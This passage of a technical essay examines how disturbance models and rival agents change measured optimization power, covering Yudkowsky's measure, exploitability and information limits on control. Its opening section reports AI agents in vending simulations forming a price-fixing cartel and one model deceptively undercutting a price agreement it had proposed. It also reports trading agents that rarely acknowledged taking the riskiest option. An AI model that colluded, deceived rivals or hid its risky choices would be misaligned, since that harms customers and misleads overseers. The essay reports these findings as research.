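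Profits changed much more. The two agents together made 342, compared with 506 for the first agent alone, because the rival offered better prices and took most of the trades. This made trading cheaper for customers. A stochastic model fitted to the market without the rival would have predicted the first agent's risk-adjusted return fairly well but its profit badly.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation in which a language model runs a vending business for a year. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, but the developer, Andon Labs, wrote the simulation in advance, and no supplier adapts its strategy to beat a particular model. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 from a starting balance of $500. When the same model ran a machine alongside rival AI systems, it formed a cartel to fix prices.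 A cartel was impossible in the single-agent version, so that version could not test whether the model would form one.

A later competition between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 shows how quickly an agent can exploit such an agreement. The three systems ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In TechCrunch's account, quoted by Reece (2026), all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol set its own price at $2.14. This made it the cheapest seller and reduced its margin on each bottle by one cent, from 65 cents to 64.

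The rivals' prices here depended on what Sol had persuaded them to do, so a model that treated them as random price changes would have left out Sol's influence. Sol could influence its rivals and read their emails, which is far less access than the Go attackers had, and it did not win. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Comparing that balance with the $8,000 result does not isolate the effect of competition, because the $8,000 result came from an older model working alone.

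Agents are hard to compare fairly when their rivals react, because replacing one agent changes what the others do afterwards, and the new agent no longer faces the same market. *CEO Arena* (2026) handles this by replacing one company's manager with a reference policy and rerunning the market with the same random numbers for the economy. The other seven managers stay in place but may respond differently.

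Eight language models each ran a company for 500 simulated days, setting prices, buying supplies and paying for research. They saw their own company's data and noisy signals about the market, and had to infer what their rivals were doing. Most had negative mean returns over 27 main runs. Some made money while the market as a whole lost money, which a single company's score would not show.

Competition can change how an agent behaves as well as how much it earns. *MemeEconomy* (2026) tracks how often trading agents choose the least safe tier of options and uses a score called the Greed Factor to judge whether they acknowledge doing so. Mistral Large's Greed Factor was 54.55 percent when it traded alone under normal conditions, 31.25 percent alone under threat of failure, and 18.3 percent in a tournament against other agents. In the tournament, it chose the least safe tier half the time but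 rarely acknowledged it. The tournament's winners were among the agents that behaved safely, so the change brought no competitive advantage.

Human customers react too, usually without hostility. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that the company had placed seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. AI agents choose the stock and set the prices, and customers can ask them for new items on Slack. A customer who gets one request granted may well make another, so the demand an agent records partly reflects its own earlier answers.

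## How the disturbance model changes measured optimization power

Any measure of what an agent achieves compares what happened with what would have happened without the agent. The latter depends largely on the disturbance model, so two engineers who assume different models can give the same controller very different scores.

### Yudkowsky's measure

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the best-known measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and takes the fraction that are at least as good as the one that occurred. The optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. An agent that gets the second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good. If only one in a million outcomes is at least as good, the score is about 20 bits.

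Yudkowsky describes the underlying probabilities as those that would hold without any optimization. Matt MacDermott and co-authors, in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), call them the default distribution, meaning the distribution of outcomes if the agent doesn't act. The score of an outcome x is then

−log₂(default probability of an outcome at least as good as x),

and the score of an action is the average over the outcomes it may lead to.

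Suppose the state in the running example, dx/dt = u + w, starts at the target, and the agent cares only about how close it is after T = 50 units of time. If w is white noise of unit intensity and the agent does nothing, the final state is normally distributed with a standard deviation of √50, about 7.1. It lies within 1 of the target 11 percent of the time, so a final distance of 1 scores 3.2 bits. With k = 1, the final state has a standard deviation of about 0.71, and the agent averages 4.6 bits.

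An agent that does nothing scores 1.44 bits on average, because its outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The useful figure for the k = 1 agent is therefore its lead over inaction, about 3.1 bits.

The score is also poor evidence that an agent is present. Yudkowsky describes it as a measure of how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimizer. A commenter on his essay objects that one should also ask how likely the outcome is with an optimizer. For example, a final distance of 3 scores 1.6 bits, but under white noise that outcome is about 740 times as likely without the k = 1 agent as with it.

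### One controller, four scores

A simpler comparison asks how much the agent narrows the range of final states. With white noise acting on both the controlled and the uncontrolled plant, the standard deviation falls from √T to 1/√(2k), a reduction of

½ log₂(2kT) bits,

which is 3.3 bits for k = 1 and T = 50. Now replace the noise with an opponent who can push with any strength up to 1. Without the agent, the opponent can bring the state anywhere between −50 and 50. With the agent, it can reach only the states between −1/k and 1/k. The reachable set shrinks by

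log₂(kT) bits,

which is 5.6 bits. Doubling k adds half a bit in the first case and a whole bit in the second.

The third score is Yudkowsky's average under noise. The fourth assumes an opponent that pushes steadily with strength 1 and holds the state at 1/k, but its default is still the uncontrolled plant in white noise.

| Gain k | Narrowing, noise in both runs | Narrowing, opponent in both runs | Yudkowsky's score, noise in both runs | Yudkowsky's score, opponent against the agent and noise in the default |
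|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 5.5 |

An opponent raises the k = 1 agent's score from 3.3 to 5.6 bits if the opponent also pushes the uncontrolled plant, and lowers the score from 4.6 to 3.2 bits if it doesn't. Without control, the effect of steady pushes grows in proportion to time, while random pushes partly cancel, so their effect grows only in proportion to the square root of time. Over 50 units of time, replacing noise with an opponent widens the uncontrolled range about 7.1 times, from 7.1 to 50. Feedback stops pushes from accumulating, so the controlled range widens only 1.4 times, from 0.71 to 1. The ratio of the uncontrolled range to the controlled range therefore grows fivefold, which adds 2.3 bits to the score.

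When the default stays the same, the opponent worsens the outcome but not the baseline it is compared with, so measured optimization power falls. Half a bit of the loss comes from the larger distance to the target, 1 instead of 0.71. The other 0.9 bits come from averaging the logarithm of the distance. Under noise, the state sometimes ends very close to the target, and those runs score highly and raise the average. An opponent who holds the state at exactly 1 prevents them.

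Yudkowsky's formula gives an infinite score if the default also includes an opponent that always pushes the uncontrolled plant as far as it can. The default state is then 50 units from the target with certainty, so the default probability of ending within 1 unit is zero. The figure of 5.6 bits instead treats every state between −50 and 50 as equally likely, in line with Yudkowsky's suggestion of counting or measuring outcomes. Nothing in the worst-case model justifies that uniform distribution, because the model contains no probabilities.

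### Noise intensity and push size

The comparison between 4.6 and 3.2 bits also depends on treating noise of intensity 1 and a push of size 1 as equally strong, which implicitly chooses a time scale. Noise intensity is a squared distance per unit of time, while the size of a push is a distance per unit of time. After one unit of time, both disturbances typically move an uncontrolled state by about 1. After 0.01 units, the noise has typically moved it about 0.1 and the push 0.01. After 50 units, the noise has typically moved it about 7 and the push 50.

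If the engineer instead matches the push to the noise over the whole run, the push moves the uncontrolled state by 7.1 in 50 units of time, so its strength is 0.14. It holds the k = 1 agent 0.14 from the target, which scores 6.0 bits against the noise-driven default. The agent then scores better against the opponent than under noise. The two scores are equal when the push has a strength of about 0.37.

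Both narrowing formulas avoid this problem because they don't contain the strength of the disturbance. Doubling the noise intensity or the push size widens the controlled and uncontrolled ranges by the same factor. This holds only when the same disturbance acts in both runs and the plant is linear.

### Final states and whole runs

A high gain scores better in all four columns of the table because none of them measures effort or anything that happens before the end. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that the time horizon and the way of combining the states along a run are both free choices. Doubling the horizon adds half a bit to the noise narrowing and one bit to the opponent narrowing, although the controller is the same. Alex Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) proposes using "optimization power" for bits per unit of time. In the running example,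 this rate falls towards zero as the run gets longer, because the bits grow only with the logarithm of T.

Suppose the agent ranks whole runs by their total cost, the integral of x² + u². For an uncontrolled plant in white noise, the probability of a cost below c over a run of length T is approximately √2 erfc(T/√(8c)) when c is well below the average cost, where erfc is the complementary error function. The table gives the score of a run with the typical cost for each gain. The default is again the plant in white noise without an agent, and the steady push has size 1.

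| Gain k | Score of a typical run under white noise | Score of a run under a steady push |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 bits | 6 bits |
| 2 | 9 bits | 9 bits |
| 5 | 5 bits | 10 bits |

Which agent scores highest now depends on the disturbance. The average and worst-case costs at the start differed in the same way, so measuring in bits still requires choosing a disturbance model.

Ranking outcomes without saying how much better one is than another causes a further difficulty under noise. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* compares an agent that gets its best or third-best outcome with equal probability and an agent that gets its second-best or fourth-best. A ranking of single outcomes doesn't show how much a larger chance of a better outcome is worth, so the comparison needs numerical values. A worst-case designer needs only the ranking, because they compare only each agent's worst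 outcome, and third-best beats fourth-best.

### Fixing the default

In *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), Altair asks what it means for the agent to be absent. One could remove the agent's matter, leave it in place but inactive, or suppose that the agent never existed. It is hard to give any of these a clear meaning for evolution or a forest fire. A commenter suggests replacing the agent's output with random noise, which would distinguish choosing actions well from merely having powerful ones. Altair replies that random outputs can be very destructive. A car with random controls jerks around and hits things, while a car with no driver stays still.

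In the running example, measured optimization power depends heavily on the default agent. Under white noise, the agent with k = 1 averages 4.6 bits when compared with an idle agent. If the default agent acts at random, with unit intensity and independently of the noise, the variance of the default state doubles and the average rises to 5.1 bits. Stronger random actions would raise it further. If the default is a weaker controller with k = 0.5, the average is 1.9 bits, not far above the 1.44 bits the weaker controller itself would get.

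Other agents make the default even harder to specify, because they may behave differently when the agent is gone. Suppose white noise drives the plant, and the agent and a partner share a target and both use the equilibrium gain of 0.577. If the agent disappears and the partner keeps its gain, the variance doubles, so the agent's contribution is half a bit. If the partner notices and raises its gain to 1, the contribution is only about 0.1 bits. The Go master who stands behind a player, ready to take over, is an extreme case of a partner who compensates.

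A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the right default distribution is essentially the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and Yudkowsky's formula captures that difference only if the default distribution does. On this view, the formula only converts a judgment about difficulty into bits. Altair defends the measure in the same discussion, saying it is meant to depend on someone's beliefs about what would happen without an optimizer. If so, two observers with different disturbance models can both correctly report different scores for the same run.

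### Versions that use utilities

MacDermott and his co-authors looked for a measure that also counts how much better one outcome is than another. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, but only the ratios of differences between these numbers have meaning, so multiplying all utilities by a positive constant or adding a constant to them should not change the measure.

One proposal, based on work by John Wentworth, turns the utilities into a probability distribution in which each additional unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows that the additional bits one action earns over another then equal the additional expected utility, so doubling every utility doubles the bits. With utility −x² in the running example, the k = 1 agent gains 49.5 bits over inaction under white noise. Measuring distance in units half as large raises the gain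 to 198 bits. In the original units, replacing the white noise with an opponent who pushes with strength 1 whether or not the agent acts raises it to about 2,500 bits.

Another proposal measures every utility from the worst possible outcome. It finds what fraction of the default expected utility above that minimum comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This removes the dependence on scale but requires specifying a worst outcome, which in the running example depends on the disturbance model. If pushes are at most 1, the worst outcome is a distance of 50. With all states in that range equally likely, a final distance of 1 scores 5.1 bits, compared with 5.6 on Yudkowsky's measure. Under Gaussian noise there is no worst outcome, so the score is undefined.

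*Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects that adding an impossible and terrible outcome can make this score arbitrarily low. In the running example, it raises the score instead. Increasing the assumed worst distance from 50 to 5,000 raises the score from 5.1 to almost exactly 5.6, because every possible outcome is now about equally far above the minimum. The utilities then stop mattering, and the score returns to Yudkowsky's. The objection still holds in that an irrelevant outcome changes the score.

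### Scores for agents among agents

Stuart Armstrong writes, in the discussion under his question *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), that an algorithm may have immense optimization power, but that this falls close to zero if competent agents try to derail its goal. In the running example, an opponent who pushes with strength 10 holds the k = 1 agent 10 units from the target, and the agent's score against the noise-driven default falls to 0.25 bits. But the agent still narrows the reachable set by 5.6 bits, because the same opponent could push an uncontrolled plant to 500. The drop Armstrong describes therefore assumes a default in which the opponent is absent or has no reason to interfere.

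Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid a single default by scoring an agent over many environments or opponents.

**Averages over environments.** Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of universal intelligence in 2007. It is

Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V(μ) is the agent's expected total reward there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simple environments count most. This extends the stochastic model to all computable environments, including those that react to the agent. A commenter on Armstrong's question points out that the measure is uncomputable and requires a prior over environments. The weights also depend on the programming language in which one measures K.

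An average of this kind can hide a serious weakness. If an attack takes 1,000 bits to describe, environments that contain it have a weight of about 2^(−1000), so an agent that always loses to it scores almost the same as one that never does. This problem is partly reduced because the weights ignore running time. A short program that learns by trial and error might find the attack during a long enough interaction, and it has far more weight than a program with the attack written into it.

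Bill Hibbard's 2011 proposal measures an agent with an adversarial prediction game. A predictor and an evader each choose a bit in every round, and both can see the earlier rounds. The predictor wins a round if the bits match, and otherwise the evader wins. Hibbard grades a predictor by how fast the running times of the evaders it defeats can grow. A predictor can't make up for failing against one fast evader by doing well against many slow ones, so this is a worst-case measure over classes of increasing difficulty. Every computable predictor has a limit, because an evader with slightly more time can run a copy of the predictor and choose the opposite bit. The score therefore reflects computing power as well as skill, and it covers only this game.

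Chess organizations and many AI evaluations rate players by their results against one another. Under the Elo system, a player rated D points above its opponent is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the game points. A 400-point rating lead means odds of 10 to 1, and each doubling of the odds adds about 120 points to the lead. Elo ratings can be computed without a default distribution, but they depend on the pool of players.

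They also assume that one number can describe each player's strength. One commenter on Armstrong's question suggests putting optimizers in a room and seeing which is left, but adds that this makes sense only if a much higher-ranked agent almost always wins. This condition fails in the Go experiments. An attacker beat KataGo in 95.7 percent of games at one search setting, which implies a lead of about 540 Elo points, yet amateurs beat the attacker and KataGo beats amateurs. If the three met equally often and each reliably beat one of the others, their ratings would be equal, and Elo would predict an even chance in every game even though every result was almost certain.

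**Exploitability.** In a zero-sum game, the exploitability of a strategy is how much worse it does against its best opponent than an optimal strategy would. The H-infinity game gives exact figures for the running example. If the state starts at 1, an opponent who pays γ² per unit of energy can hold an agent with gain k to a score of

γ²(k − √(k² − (1 + k²)/γ²)),

provided that the number under the square root isn't negative. If it is negative, the opponent can make the score as large as it likes. Subtracting the equilibrium score, P = γ/√(γ² − 1), gives the exploitability. The table sets it beside the average cost when the agent faces unit white noise half the time and a steady push of size 1 the other half.

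| Gain k | Average cost over the two environments | Exploitability, γ² = 4 | Exploitability, γ² = 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.02 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.82 | 1.64 | 1.54 |

The k = 1 agent is almost unexploitable when the opponent's energy use is heavily penalized and completely exploitable when the penalty is small. Exploitability therefore still depends on the limits or penalties that the evaluator places on the opponent. For a large neural network, a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability. The ring-shaped attack on KataGo, for example, exploited a weakness that was already there, and finding it changed researchers' estimate of KataGo's exploitability. Like minimax play, exploitability also loses much of its meaning outside zero-sum games.

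### Information as a limit on the score

An agent can narrow the range of outcomes only as far as its observations allow. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, express this in terms of entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain the state is. Their bound is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

ΔH_closed is the amount by which a controller that observes the state can reduce the state's entropy, and ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without observing it. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the state and the controller, or the number of bits the controller has learned about the state. Each of these bits allows at most one more bit of entropy reduction.

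Once the controller has a particular reading, its action is fixed, so from there it can reduce entropy by at most ΔH_open. The reading itself has already reduced uncertainty by I(X;C) on average. Someone who doesn't know the reading is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so the total reduction cannot exceed ΔH_open + I(X;C). The initial distribution alone is not enough to compute ΔH_open, because the controller starts from the narrower distribution left by the reading. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, therefore takes the maximum over all starting distributions.

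A simple example is a switch that is either 0 or 1, which a controller can flip or leave alone. Flipping the switch without seeing it doesn't make its position any less uncertain, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller that sees the switch can always set it to 0, which removes all the uncertainty about its position (at most one bit).

In the running example, suppose white noise acts for 50 units of time without control, and the agent can then shift the state once by any amount. A fixed shift moves the distribution without narrowing it, so ΔH_open is again zero. To match the k = 1 agent's final standard deviation of 0.71, the agent must learn at least 3.3 bits about the state. A sensor with an error variance of about 0.5 supplies that much, and the best shift then reaches the bound. If the state could be anywhere between −50 and 50 and the agent had to guarantee a final distance of at most 1, it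 would need to tell 50 intervals apart, which takes 5.6 bits. So when the agent can act only once, the narrowing formulas also give the minimum information it needs.

The bound covers a single action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes that analogous results for physical entropy under repeated control were derived separately. Low entropy also does not guarantee success, since an opponent who holds the state at exactly 50 leaves no uncertainty about it. Touchette and Lloyd themselves say that control requires more than limiting entropy. Yudkowsky's measure instead counts only outcomes at least as good as the one achieved.

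### Ordinary and zero-error capacity

An agent often receives its observations through a channel that loses or corrupts some messages. The channel's ordinary capacity, which Claude Shannon defined in 1948, is the highest rate at which it can carry information with as small a probability of error as desired. Its zero-error capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry information with no errors. A channel that loses each one-bit message independently with probability 0.1 has an ordinary capacity of 0.9 bits per message and a zero-error capacity of zero, since it might lose every message.

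If a plant's state grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step unless corrected, the controller needs at least log₂ 1.2, or about 0.26 bits per step, to keep up. When no disturbance acts on the plant, the channel's ordinary capacity determines whether the controller can do this. The abstract of *An Analogue of Shannon Information Theory for Detection and Stabilization* (2007) gives this result for noise-free plants in general, so the lossy channel is more than good enough.

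Matveev and Savkin, in *Shannon Zero Error Capacity and the Problem of Almost Sure Observability* (2005), show that even an arbitrarily small disturbance changes which channels let a remote observer keep its estimate of the state within a bounded error with probability 1. If disturbances of any size up to D may occur, however small D is, the channel's zero-error capacity must be at least the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors of the plant's unstable directions. Any greater zero-error capacity is sufficient. On a channel that loses one message in ten at random, the error eventually exceeds every bound, whatever the coding scheme.

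Long runs of lost messages explain this. Without disturbances, the observer only has to learn the starting state, and its error shrinks exponentially. The longest run of losses grows only with the logarithm of time, so by the time a long run occurs, the error is too small for the run to matter. With disturbances, each step adds a new unknown. Over five losses in a row, disturbances of size D can build up an error of about 7.4D, and such a run happens on average once in 110,000 steps. Ten in a row allow an error of about 26D and happen on average once in 11 billion steps, and runs of every length eventually occur.

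Matveev and Savkin obtain the same limit when the disturbances are random, independent and confined to a tiny region, so the result does not depend on an opponent. Zero-error capacity becomes the limit when any continuing disturbance is combined with the demand that the error stay bounded forever with probability 1. An engineer who accepts a weaker guarantee can use the lossy channel. If each message that arrives can carry as much detail as the engineer likes, the average squared error stays finite, as does the average of every power of the error up to the twelfth, but the average of the thirteenth power is infinite.

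*A Nonstochastic Information Theory for Communication and State Estimation* (2011) goes further. It treats the channel and the starting state as uncertain without assigning them any probabilities, and it recovers essentially the same condition. Matveev and Savkin's model combines a random channel with disturbances that, in their main theorem, may take any allowed value. *Zero-Error Feedback Capacity for Bounded Stabilization and Finite-State Additive Noise Channels* (2021) extends the theory to channels with memory, in which an error may make further errors more likely.

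Unreliable actuators produce a similar gap. *Control Capacity* (2017) defines how many bits of growth an actuator can counteract per step, in Shannon and zero-error versions. Suppose an actuator delivers anything from half to one and a half times the ordered action, with all values equally likely. In the worst case, the best order halves the state at each step, so the zero-error capacity is 1 bit and the controller can handle a plant whose state doubles at each step. On typical runs, a somewhat smaller order reduces the state about sixfold per step, or 2.6 bits. If the plant tripled the state at each step, the state would therefore shrink on almost every run, but it could grow if the actuator kept making the worst possible error. If the actuator's error has no limit, the zero-error capacity is zero.

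Zero-error quantities are also harder to compute. Matveev and Savkin note that nobody has a general formula for zero-error capacity without feedback. Boche, Böck and Deppe (2021), in *On the Semi-Decidability of Remote State Estimation and Stabilization*, ask whether a program could determine from a description of any plant and channel whether stabilization is possible. The answer depends largely on whether a disturbance acts on the plant. An evaluator may therefore be unable to calculate a guaranteed score even with a complete description of the system.

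### What a reported score must specify

A score in bits is reproducible only if the evaluator states which outcomes count, how the agent ranks them and when the measurement takes place. The evaluator also has to describe the disturbance in both runs, with and without the agent, and say who chooses it, what they can observe and how strong it may be. If noise acts in one run and an opponent in the other, the report needs the time scale on which the evaluator judged them comparable. The remaining choice is whether the score is an average, a worst case or a level that the agent reaches with a stated probability. For the running example, a complete statement would be:

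The plant starts at the target, and white noise of the same intensity acts on it with and without the agent. When outcomes are ranked by distance from the target after 50 units of time, the agent with k = 1 averages 4.6 bits of optimization power, while an agent that does nothing averages 1.44 bits.

When an agent's environment contains other agents, the evaluator should name the opponents and state whether they could practise against the agent and how much computation went into finding a best response. The evaluator should also state what the others would do if the agent were absent. Without that, readers can't tell whether to credit the k = 0.577 agent and its partner with half a bit or a tenth of a bit.

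Estimates of the default need error bars too. An evaluator who simulates 1,000 default runs and finds none as good as the agent's can't support a score much above 8 bits at 95 percent confidence, because even if the default probability of such a run were 0.3 percent, 1,000 runs would include none about 5 percent of the time. The score of 11 bits for the k = 1 agent's total cost comes from a formula that holds only if the noise is white. If the real disturbance were calm for long periods, low-cost runs without the agent would be much more common and the true score would be lower.
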